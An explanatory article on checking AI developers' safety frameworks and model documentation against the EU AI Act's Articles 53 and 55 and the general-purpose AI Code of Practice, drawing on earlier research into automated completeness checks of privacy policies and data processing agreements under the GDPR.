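# Checking AI safety frameworks and model documentation against the EU AI Act

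## The obligations, the documents and what a check can ask

Checking AI safety documents against the EU AI Act means comparing what a company has written about its AI models with what the Act requires it to do and to record. The companies that develop the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish safety frameworks, their standing policies for managing severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. With a new model they usually also release a system card, or model card, which reports the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Developers were publishing both kinds of document before the Act's rules applied to them, so the documents do not follow the law's order or vocabulary. A reader has to work out which passage addresses which duty, and sometimes the relevant passage is in a document that is not public.

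### What the Act requires

Most of the AI Act concerns finished products, which it calls "AI systems", and the rules are strictest for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the working threshold for such a model as 10²³ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, during training (CSET, 2025). The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

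Article 53(1) applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must draw up technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. It must also inform downstream providers, the companies that integrate the model into their own systems. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only this summary has to be "publicly available", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

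Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. For the authorities, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* covers architecture, licence, training data, computing power and energy use. For the most capable models, it also covers evaluation results and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. For downstream companies, the European Commission's *Annex XII* is shorter and more practical, covering what the model is for, how to integrate it, how much input it accepts and where its training data came from. Providers of free and open-source models need neither set of documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

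"Systemic risk" is the Act's label for its most capable class of models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (see the marked-up copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

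Providers in this class owe four further duties under Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
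- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Finding a passage in a document settles much more under Article 53 than under Article 55. Article 53 is largely about documentation, and a provider whose technical documentation is complete, accurate and current has done most of what Article 53(1)(a) requires. Article 55 mostly governs what the provider does, which a document may not reflect. A well-written page on cybersecurity does not prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone copying the model would need), and a provider could have excellent security without publishing anything about it.

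### The Code of Practice and its legal effect

A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves much unspecified. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail, and on 10 July 2025 the Commission released a three-chapter code for general-purpose AI.

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) deals with the documentation for authorities and downstream companies. According to its introduction, it covers Section 1 of Annex XI and all of Annex XII. The evaluation results and adversarial tests in Section 2 of Annex XI fall under the Safety and Security chapter, so anyone who compares a system card with the Transparency chapter alone will miss the part of the annex closest to what system cards report. The Copyright chapter adds detail to the copyright policy, including rules on web crawling.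 Neither chapter replaces the public training summary, for which the AI Office has its own template.

The Safety and Security chapter is the longest, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each of its measures. A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and compares them with risk tiers it has defined in advance. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable; otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess again. Every signatory must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each provider decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as CSET points out, so two companies can both follow the Code fully and accept quite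 different risks.

The Code sometimes sets a specific number where the Act uses a general phrase. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists the Code's deadlines for reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

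Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the Safety and Security chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, while Meta declined to sign.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Complying with one gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. A provider that uses neither route has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Many summaries misstate the legal effect of signing a code. CSET, for example, wrote that adherence brings a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators will assume that a signatory complies with the Act.

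Article 56 adds no presumption of compliance either. Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, not whether the companies that signed it comply. The original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", but even that would not create a presumption that a particular signatory complies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* still includes the general validity clause, though the 2026 amendments may have removed it.

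The distinction matters because a presumption would normally require the Commission to show that the provider had fallen short. A signatory of the Code instead has a recognised way to argue that it complies, and the Commission can still find the argument unconvincing.

Signing the Code does bring advantages. Article 101 obliges the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. According to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The guidelines also suggest that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, which is a document check that the provider performs on itself with access to everything.

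### Who sees which document

A Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a safety framework, is a policy for all of a signatory's models with systemic risk. It sets out when the signatory will run evaluations, its risk tiers and the reasons for them, the safeguards for each tier, and who inside the company is responsible for what. The signatory must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The Model Report covers a single model. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why it judged that model's risks acceptable, and support this with a record of its risk analysis and safeguards. The Model Documentation Form, from the Transparency chapter, records technical specifications, data sources and energy figures.

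| Document | Who receives it | Must the provider publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the signatory confirming it | A summary only, under narrow conditions |
| Model Report | The AI Office, before release | A summary only, under narrow conditions |
| Model Documentation Form | The AI Office on request; downstream companies get the information they need within 14 days | No, though the Code encourages it |
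| Copyright policy | No fixed recipient | No, though the Code encourages a summary |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | Yes, under Article 53(1)(d) |
| System card | Everyone, where the company chooses to release one | Articles 53 and 55 contain no such duty |

The narrow conditions for publication determine how much an outsider can check. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", in the wording CSET quotes. This duty does not apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than others already on the EU market. CSET regretted this, saying that it sharply limits public scrutiny.

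Full frameworks are nevertheless easy to find, partly because of California's SB 53. This law, which Kodama and Chen also describe, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks on their websites and comply with it, or face fines of up to one million dollars per violation. A check against European law may therefore use a text that the company published to comply with California law or out of habit.

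A system card can overlap heavily with a Model Report, but Articles 53 and 55 leave the company to decide what goes into the card. An outsider who finds nothing in a card about the security of model weights can conclude only that the card doesn't cover it, since the Model Report may cover it at length. The outsider cannot count on getting that material from the AI Office either, because the Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to documents that the authorities obtain under Articles 53 and 55.

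### Dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to demand information and access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can now reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a missing document for one of these models may not yet be a breach.

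The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. It is the source of reports that the EU has delayed the Act. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028, but not the obligations for general-purpose models. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists those obligations among the rules that continue to apply, and the wording of the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1) is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's amended text.

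Some changes have minor effects on these providers, but none alter what the technical documentation must contain. The Commission now judges whether a code of practice is adequate, a task previously given to the AI Office and the AI Board, an advisory body. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. This shift is smaller than it looks because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The AI Office has also gained exclusive oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

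### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a provider's safety framework says, "Independent experts will have at least twenty business days with every new model before we release it." The figure comes from the Code, which, according to Kodama and Chen, recommends at least twenty business days of access for evaluators.

Coverage is whether the document contains text that answers the requirement, which a careful reader can judge from the document alone. To test it, a checker turns the requirement into a criterion, which is one question with a rule for what text satisfies it. Here the question might be "Does the framework provide for external evaluation before release, and does it state how long the evaluators get?" The sentence does both, so the answer is yes.

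Adequacy is whether the measure would be good enough if the provider carried it out. The sentence looks weaker here because it doesn't specify which version of the model the experts receive. If they get only the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, they may learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. The Code lists versions with minimal safeguards, and access to the model's internal activity, among the things evaluators may need. People who test models would have to judge how useful twenty days with a restricted version would be, and they may well disagree.

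Practice is what the provider does. Suppose the experts received the model six business days before release. Rereading the framework would not reveal this, because the wording of the commitment is the same whether or not the company keeps it. This mismatch between commitment and practice is a declared-practice gap, and finding it requires evidence from outside the document, such as access logs or the experts' own account.

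The provider has broken its commitment but may still have complied with the Act, because Article 55(1)(a) requires state-of-the-art evaluation and does not mention outside experts or a number of days. The twenty days are a recommendation in the voluntary Code, which does not require external evaluators when a new model is similarly safe or safer. The Commission might find that the provider's internal tests were enough, or that they were so poor that twenty days of outside testing would not have made up for them. The Court of Justice can review any fine the Commission imposes. In California, the same six days could themselves be a violation, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

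Conversely, a provider that gives outside experts thirty days with an unrestricted model but never writes this down in its framework fails on coverage, though it may do well on everything else. The Code also treats two of these questions as distinct, requiring signatories that review their own frameworks to assess adequacy and adherence separately.

### Scoring a check

People and programs make mistakes even on coverage, the easiest of the four to settle, so researchers need a way to count them. Suppose careful readers have established that a framework leaves 20 of 100 criteria unanswered, and a program flags 25 gaps, of which 15 are real. Its precision, the share of flagged gaps that are real, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real gaps that it flagged, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Low precision wastes a lawyer's time on false alarms, while low recall leaves real omissions undetected.

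Precision or recall alone is easy to inflate. A program that flagged all 100 criteria would have perfect recall but only 20% precision. Plain accuracy is no better, because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of the 100. Even a program with perfect precision and recall would not flag the sentence about twenty business days, because the text is there.

Both figures also take for granted that somebody knows which gaps are real. In practice that knowledge comes from human readers, so it matters how far the readers agree. Imagine two lawyers who go through the same 100 criteria. Each marks 90 as covered and 10 as gaps, and they give the same answer on 84. That sounds respectable. But two people who scattered their ten gaps at random would agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far the readers got beyond that level,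 as a share of how far they could have got:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best-known version of this measure is Cohen's kappa. The two lawyers score 0.11 because each found ten gaps, but only two of those gaps were the same. If researchers tested a program against readers like these, its precision and recall would depend mostly on which lawyer wrote the answer key.

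## How privacy policies were checked against the GDPR

Checks of this kind were first developed for privacy policies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to tell people who it is, what it wants their data for, how long it will keep the data, who else will receive the data and what rights they have. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it obtains them from somewhere else. Most controllers try to meet both requirements with a privacy policy.

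This duty suits a document check unusually well, because a company meets much of it through what it writes in its policy. For example, a bank that must tell its customers that it passes their data to tax authorities can do so with a sentence in the policy. If that sentence is missing, the bank has probably failed in the duty, however carefully its staff handle the data.

In August 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to give people information the GDPR requires. According to the DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021), the inquiry covered what WhatsApp told users and non-users, including about the processing of data between it and other Facebook companies. The DPC had proposed a smaller fine, but the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, instructed it to increase the amount. *DPC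 fines WhatsApp €225 million for transparency failings* (2021), a summary by the law firm ByrneWallace Shields, lists breaches of Articles 13 and 14, among others, and one of the failings was that people received too little information.

The case also shows why a policy's text is enough to check much of a company's compliance, but not all of it. The inquiry examined whether WhatsApp had provided the required information and whether that information was transparent, and some of the people concerned had never used the app. A policy can contain every required item and still be hard to find or follow.

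### From two articles to 23 criteria

In *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies*, Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues (2021) built a program that looks for items missing from a privacy policy. They were software engineering researchers, mostly at the University of Luxembourg, who worked with legal experts from the law firm Linklaters. Before automating the check, they had to decide what a policy should contain.

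The researchers began with Articles 13 and 14 and followed the cross-references to nine more articles. They named each type of information, using the law's own words where they could. They then tested the types on 30 real policies and split those that were too broad. For example, they divided "origin of personal data" into direct and indirect, and indirect origins into third parties, public sources and cookies. This took four rounds of about a month each and some 30 hours of meetings with the legal experts, who disagreed mainly about the finer divisions and how the types related to one another. The result was 56 information types on three levels, with a glossary linking them to GDPR articles.

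The researchers wrote 23 criteria to determine which of the types a given policy needs. Each criterion has a requirement, and most also have a condition that must hold before the requirement applies. The researchers took these conditions from the wording of the law. Under Article 13, a controller "shall" give its identity and contact details, so every policy must include them. The controller must give the same details for its representative in the EU "where applicable", so the researchers made that criterion apply only if the controller is outside Europe.

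Whether some criteria apply depends on facts that policies often leave out. The legal experts therefore asked for a short questionnaire for someone who knows both the law and the company. Its six questions include whether the company plans to send data outside Europe, whether anyone else will receive the data, and whether the company collects the data directly. A company's own lawyer can answer these easily, but an outsider with only the policy has to guess. An outsider who guesses wrong will apply an irrelevant criterion or omit a relevant one.

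The program reports a "violation" when a mandatory item is missing and a "warning" when the item is present but lacks some detail. The researchers treat violations as direct breaches of the GDPR and leave warnings for a lawyer to decide.

### The consent rule, worked through

The researchers illustrate the method with the privacy policy of a fictional Hikari Bank. The GDPR lets a controller process data on several legal grounds, such as a contract, a legal obligation or the person's consent. A controller that relies on consent must also tell people that they can withdraw it. The ground comes from Article 6(1)(a) and the duty to mention withdrawal from Article 13(2)(c), so the rule joins two parts of the law:

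- Condition: the policy gives consent as a legal ground.
- Requirement: the policy states the right to withdraw consent.

A gap exists only when the condition holds and the requirement fails. A policy that relies entirely on contracts passes, whether or not it mentions withdrawal. Hikari Bank says in its list of legal grounds that it processes sensitive data "based on your consent", and a later passage on customers' rights includes withdrawal, so it passes too. Had the bank left out the later passage, the earlier one would have turned the silence into a gap. (The full criterion also requires three other rights to appear whenever a policy relies on consent: erasure, objection and portability, the right to take one's data elsewhere.)

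To apply the rule, the program has to recognise both statements however a company words them. The researchers collected 234 policies from the investment fund industry, about 60% of them from Linklaters, with 19,847 sentences in all. One researcher labelled the information types in the first 30 policies, and four trained outsiders labelled the rest. When another researcher rechecked 24 policies, chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 on individual sentences and 0.87 on whole policies. Agreement on whole policies matters more here because the criterion only needs the policy to state the purpose of processing somewhere, and two readers can agree that it does while disagreeing about which sentence states it.

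The researchers used 186 policies to build the program and kept 48 for testing. The program first replaces specific names with general ones, so that "Japan" becomes "location". It then converts each sentence into a list of 100 numbers by averaging the lists that represent its words, so sentences with related vocabulary get similar numbers. To find possible labels for a sentence, the program uses classifiers trained on the labelled sentences, measures how close the sentence is to the average of sentences that already have a given label, and searches for keywords. Either of the first two methods can assign a broad type by itself. If neither does, the program accepts a narrower type only when two methods agree on it. It uses keywords to choose among the finest subdivisions because there were too few examples of them to train on.

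In the last step, the program checks the neighbouring sentences. It might have labelled a sentence about sending data abroad as one about portability because the sentence contains the words "transfer", "personal" and "data". If no nearby sentence concerns people's rights, the program drops the label.

Only then do the rules run, and they can turn a mistake about what the policy says into either kind of error:

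| Mistake in reading the policy | What happens under the consent rule |
|---|---|
| The program overlooks the sentence relying on consent | The rule never applies, so a real gap can go unreported |
| It sees reliance on consent where there is none | It raises a false alarm if the policy doesn't mention withdrawal |
| It overlooks the sentence on withdrawal | It raises a false alarm |
| It mistakes another sentence for the right to withdraw | It leaves a real gap unreported |

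### What the program found, and what keywords missed

In the 48 test policies, the human labels implied 334 gaps, of which 285 were violations and 49 were warnings. The program reported 323 gaps. Of these, 300 were real and 23 were false alarms, and it missed 34:

precision = 300 / (300 + 23) = 92.9%

recall = 300 / (300 + 34) = 89.8%

For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler program that used only the keyword lists. It found 174 gaps, missed 159 and raised 82 false alarms, for a precision of 68.0% and a recall of 52.3%.

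Keywords fail partly because policies use the same words for different duties. "Protect" may refer to security measures, to the data protection officer (the person who oversees a company's handling of personal data) or to safeguards for transfers abroad. Other information has no consistent wording. One policy may list the recipients of data as tax authorities and auditors, and another may list technology providers and credit agencies, so no word list will cover every organisation that a company might name.

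The keyword program's recall on gaps was low because it often reported information that wasn't in the policies, and each such mistake could hide a gap. It did detect 90.1% of the information that was there. The clearest case is contact details for the data protection officer, which the program reported in 46 of the 48 policies when only 21 had them. It therefore caught only 2 of the 27 gaps, while the fuller program caught 26. A tool that matches text too loosely will make documents look more complete than they are.

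The headline figures for the fuller program also need adjusting, because the researchers assumed in the test that all the conditions that depend on the questionnaire were met. They therefore expected every policy to name an EU representative, although only a controller outside Europe needs one. Of the 48 policies, 45 named none, and the two criteria on representatives account for 90 of the 300 correct findings. Without those two criteria, precision is 90.5% and recall 86.1%. These results are still strong, but some of the gaps the program found may concern information that the law did not require. The same assumption is why all 48 policies counted as incomplete.

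Performance also varied by criterion. Controllers must sometimes say whether a person is obliged to provide data and what happens if they refuse. The program found 17 of the 22 gaps here and raised five false alarms. Companies usually write this disclosure as a conditional sentence, which can take many forms. Amaral and colleagues also thought it was too early to assume that the program would be as accurate in industries other than investment funds.

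### "Complete", but not "compliant"

The researchers call a passing policy "complete" rather than "compliant" because the program detects only whether the required kinds of information are present. The Linklaters experts regarded completeness as a prerequisite for compliance. A missing item can be enough to show a breach, but a lawyer still has to answer most of the harder questions when every item is present.

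A passage can address a required topic without giving enough information. For example, a bank that promises to keep data "no longer than necessary" has addressed retention but hasn't given its customers a date. Similarly, Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* that listing people's rights is insufficient, because controllers must also explain what the rights mean and how to use them. A bare list passes under the 2021 criteria, though the researchers hoped to consider the meaning of sentences in later work.

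A policy may also contradict itself. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) describes a company promising not to sell personal information, then saying elsewhere in the same document that it shares this information with advertising partners. A completeness check could credit both passages. A policy may also be untrue. Other researchers have compared policies with what apps do, but that requires evidence about the apps, and the 2021 program reads only policies.

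"Complete" therefore refers only to coverage. A program can judge coverage and people can check its answer against the text, which is a large part of why the results were so good.

### Contracts that promise conduct

The same group soon applied the approach to data processing agreements, the contracts that Article 28 of the GDPR requires between a controller and a processor. If a university hires an accounting office to run its payroll, the university is the controller and the accounting office is the processor, a company that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 also sets out much of what the contract must contain. For *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022), Amaral, Azeem and colleagues worked with legal experts to write 45 requirements for these agreements. They treated 26 as mandatory and took the other 19 from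 good drafting practice.

Of the 26 mandatory requirements, 19 are promises by the processor. For instance, it "shall" process data only on the controller's documented instructions, and return or delete the data when the service ends. The researchers do use the word "compliance" here, which is defensible for the contract itself because Article 28 requires it to include these promises. But the accounting office could sign an agreement containing all of them and still keep every payslip after the service ends. A sentence about recipients in a privacy policy can fulfil the duty to inform by itself, while a clause in a processing agreement records a duty that somebody still has to carry out. Much of a safety framework also consists of statements that somebody still has to act on.

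The wording of promises also called for a different technique, because scoring a clause's similarity to a requirement on a scale from 0 to 1 works poorly. In the researchers' example, a clause on written agreements with subcontractors scored 0.57 against the rule on documented instructions, which it does not satisfy. Another clause meets the requirement to state the nature and purpose of the processing but scored only 0.38 against it.

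The researchers instead broke each promise into a semantic frame, a record of who does what, to what, and under which limits. For the rule on instructions, the actor is the processor, the action is processing, the object is personal data, and the constraint is "only on documented instructions from the controller". The program breaks up each contract clause in the same way and compares the parts. If a clause lacks the constraint, the program finds a partial match and can report what is missing.

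The researchers developed the program on 24 agreements and tested it on 30 others, which three law students had labelled. It found 618 of 750 gaps and raised 76 false alarms, giving a precision of 89.1% and a recall of 82.4%. A version built from off-the-shelf language tools scored about 17 percentage points lower on both. A practised person takes around half an hour to read an agreement of about 200 sentences, while the program takes about two and a half minutes.

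The overall recall overstates how well the program finds the omissions that matter most in law, though. More than half of the 750 gaps concern optional clauses, and some of these clauses hardly ever appear in real agreements, so a program that reports them missing is nearly always right. For the 26 mandatory requirements alone, the row-by-row results give a recall of about 70%, which means the program missed roughly three in ten of those omissions.

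A human reviewer can recover much of the loss by rereading the best-matching clause for each requirement where the program records a weak match. This means rereading about 12 sentences in an average agreement, and it raises overall recall to 93.9%. The reviewer can find these clauses because Amaral and colleagues designed the program to show which clause it relied on.

### Language models take over the reading

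Both programs took months to build, and each handles one type of document. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can work from written instructions with few or no examples. Cory and colleagues tested how precisely such models can locate the information that Articles 13 and 14 require. They divided the two articles into 21 requirements, such as the controller's name, the retention period and the right to complain, and chose a varied sample of 200 Android app policies. They asked eight models to mark the exact words that addressed each requirement and then review their own markings.

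To make the answer key, six experts corrected annotations that a language model had drafted. Two experts reviewed each passage separately, and a panel resolved their disagreements. Correcting a draft is quicker than annotating from scratch, but it still took each person about 15 minutes per policy. It may also favour the models a little, since a tired reviewer can leave a plausible mistake uncorrected.

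The study combines precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did best. It identified which requirements a passage addressed with a precision of 0.687 and a recall of 0.778, for an F1 of 0.729. Its F1 fell to 0.589 when it also had to mark the right words. Scores were above 0.8 for names and contact details, but no model scored above 0.387 on retention periods, because companies tend to explain retention in long sentences with no clear beginning or end. The models also confused information that policies don't clearly separate, such as the purpose of processing data and the legal ground for it.

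When asked to check their own work, the models generally found more but also added more false labels. With Meta's Llama 3.3, recall rose from 0.816 to 0.845 while precision dropped from 0.529 to 0.398. The request apparently encouraged the models to add labels more than to remove them. As the keyword program showed, surplus labels can hide gaps in a policy.

These scores are lower than those of the 2021 program, but the task was much harder because Cory and colleagues judged every passage, while a completeness check needs only one correct passage in the policy. Their models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

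A more direct comparison came in July 2026. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, ran six older tools and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. Two of the tools check completeness under the GDPR. AutoCompliance covers Article 13 and learned from labelled sentences. PolicyChecker covers both articles and analyses who does what in each sentence, much as the contract checker does. Each model received a short prompt that only named the task and a detailed one that included definitions and legal criteria. The researchers wrote the answer key by hand. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

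| Task | Older tool | Gemini, short prompt | Gemini, detailed prompt | GPT-5.2, short prompt | GPT-5.2, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 (AutoCompliance) | 48.0 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (PolicyChecker) | 68.7 | 79.1 | 89.9 | 60.4 | 89.4 |

The models did better in seven of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But the study covered only ten policies, and the 2021 program was not among the tools it tested.

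One of the language models' successes is debatable. A policy said that the company verifies people's identity before granting them access to their data. The language models counted this as a statement of the right of access, but AutoCompliance did not. Aryal and colleagues scored the models as correct because the sentence implies that people can get access. A stricter lawyer might object that a sentence about identity checks tells customers little about their right. The score depends on how explicit a statement has to be, which the people writing the criterion must decide.

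The models were much weaker at finding contradictions. The best combination of model and prompt reported 19 contradictions in the ten policies, of which five were real. The older tool reported five, none of them real. Recognising that a policy mentions data retention is easier than working out whether two sentences far apart in the text can both be true.

The older tools still have some advantages. They run on a laptop at no cost per document, while the experiments with the two models cost about $350 for ten policies. When a tool fails, its developers can trace the failure to a particular rule, which they cannot do with a language model. One tool, PoliGraph, summarised what data companies collect with a precision of 98.2%, higher than either model's, though it found only about half of the data collection described in the policies. Aryal and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that uses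 fixed rules for simple cases and language models for difficult ones.

Language models can quote the sentence behind each answer, which is useful in legal work because a lawyer can check the quotation in seconds. In the contradiction task, between 92% and 98% of the quoted sentences matched the policy, depending on the model and prompt. In the mismatches that the researchers examined, the model had shortened or merged sentences, not invented them.

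Language models remove much of the work of automating the checks, but somebody still has to read the law and write the criteria. On the harder of the two GDPR tasks, GPT-5.2 scored below the older tool with the short prompt. It scored 29 points higher when the prompt spelled out what the law requires and when. Amaral and colleagues had estimated that 30 to 40% of the effort of adapting their method to another law would go into the information types and criteria, and the rest into automation.

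## Turning the AI Act into checkable criteria

The GDPR criteria came mainly from two articles that list what a company must tell people, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act mix several kinds of duty, often in the same sentence. Article 55(1)(c), for example, requires a provider to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. "Does the framework cover serious incidents?" would be a poor criterion for that sentence, because careful readers will disagree on the answer when a company describes how it tracks incidents but not how it reports them.

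### Taking a provision apart

The drafter starts by splitting the provision into separate duties, noting for each one who must do what, when, to what standard and with what record. In Article 55(1)(c) the provider has three things to do, but the Act leaves most of the other details open. The Code supplies them for signatories, in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces:

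| Action | What the signatory does | When | To what standard | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Looks for incidents, using sources such as media reports, social media and research papers | Throughout the model's life | Appropriate processes and resources | Relevant information about each incident |
| Document | Records nine kinds of information, including the harm, the chain of events and the root cause | As information becomes available | To the best of its knowledge | Documentation, kept for at least five years |
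| Report | Sends the AI Office an initial report, updates and a final report | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Detail appropriate to the severity | The reports themselves |

A company can have a duty without having to write it into its safety framework. The Code requires the framework to give a "high-level description" of how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and its glossary classifies incident reporting as a form of mitigation. The framework should therefore describe how the company reports incidents, but it need not repeat the deadlines. If a criterion required the words "within two days", a signatory that met every deadline could still fail it. The drafter therefore also has to establish which document must contain the required text.

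Small differences in the Code's wording affect what goes into a criterion. Under its glossary, items listed after "including" are a compulsory minimum, while those listed after "such as" or "examples" are only illustrative. Measure 8.3 gives anonymous staff surveys as an example of a sign of good risk culture, so a framework that doesn't mention surveys has no gap on that point.

Where a provision's wording is unclear, its purpose can help in interpreting it. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) applies this approach to Measure 7.1, which requires a Model Report to specify how the signatory intends its model to behave. The specification must include the model's principles and "the system prompt", the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The Code doesn't settle how detailed the principles must be, or which prompt to provide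 when a company's app and its developer interface use different ones.

Chan argues that the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether the signatory's safeguards are appropriate, and derives four criteria from that purpose. For instance, the principles must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. A rule against helping to build chemical or biological weapons is too vague alone, because it leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. The signatory must also provide the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, and explain how the model should handle significant conflicts between its principles and instructions. Covering only significant conflicts keeps the task manageable, since OpenAI's published specification, for example, has more than 30 principles and therefore over 400 pairs that could conflict.

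A stricter reader could reply that "the system prompt" is singular and that one prompt is enough. Both readings are defensible, so the criterion should state which one it uses. Otherwise a disagreement about what the law requires will look like a mistake in reading the document.

### Choosing between the Act and the Code

The drafter must also decide whether to measure gaps against the Act or the Code. The Code is the natural choice for a signatory, because it is more specific and the company has promised to follow it. A company that hasn't signed is bound only by the Act, though the Commission encourages it to compare its measures with the Code's.

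Checks against the Code and against the law can produce different results. A framework that doesn't assign responsibility for systemic risk has a gap under the Code, but not necessarily under Article 55, which doesn't mention assigning responsibility. Conversely, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the Code's Copyright chapter doesn't guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret.

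*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. It also found no harmonised standard yet for general-purpose models.

A checker can write criteria from the Code, then note which article of the Act each one supports and whether the Act's wording requires the same thing. The results can then list gaps under the Code separately from possible breaches of the Act.

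### Duties to disclose, to keep records and to act

What a passage can establish depends on the type of duty. With a duty to disclose, publishing the text is the performance. With a duty to keep records or hand them over, a public document is only a trace of a file that the public can't see. With a duty to act, the text is the company's statement about its own conduct. Several provisions in Articles 53 and 55 combine two of these types:

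| Provision | Type of duty | What a public text can show |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a): technical documentation | Record | That the company has some of the information |
| 53(1)(b): information for downstream companies | Record | Which information is open to everyone, but not what customers receive privately |
| 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Record and act | That a policy exists, but not that the company's web crawlers follow it |
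| 53(1)(d): summary of training content | Disclose | That the company has published the summary, and what is in it |
| 55(1)(a): evaluation and adversarial testing | Act and record | Which tests the company reports |
| 55(1)(b): assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Act | Which risks and safeguards the company describes |
| 55(1)(c): serious incidents | Act and record | That the company describes a reporting process |
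| 55(1)(d): cybersecurity | Act | Which protections the company states it has |

Only the training summary is purely a duty to disclose, apart from a few smaller duties in the Code, such as publishing the criteria for choosing outside evaluators who will study a model after its release. These disclosures must still be accurate. A published training summary that left out a major source of data would not be a proper summary.

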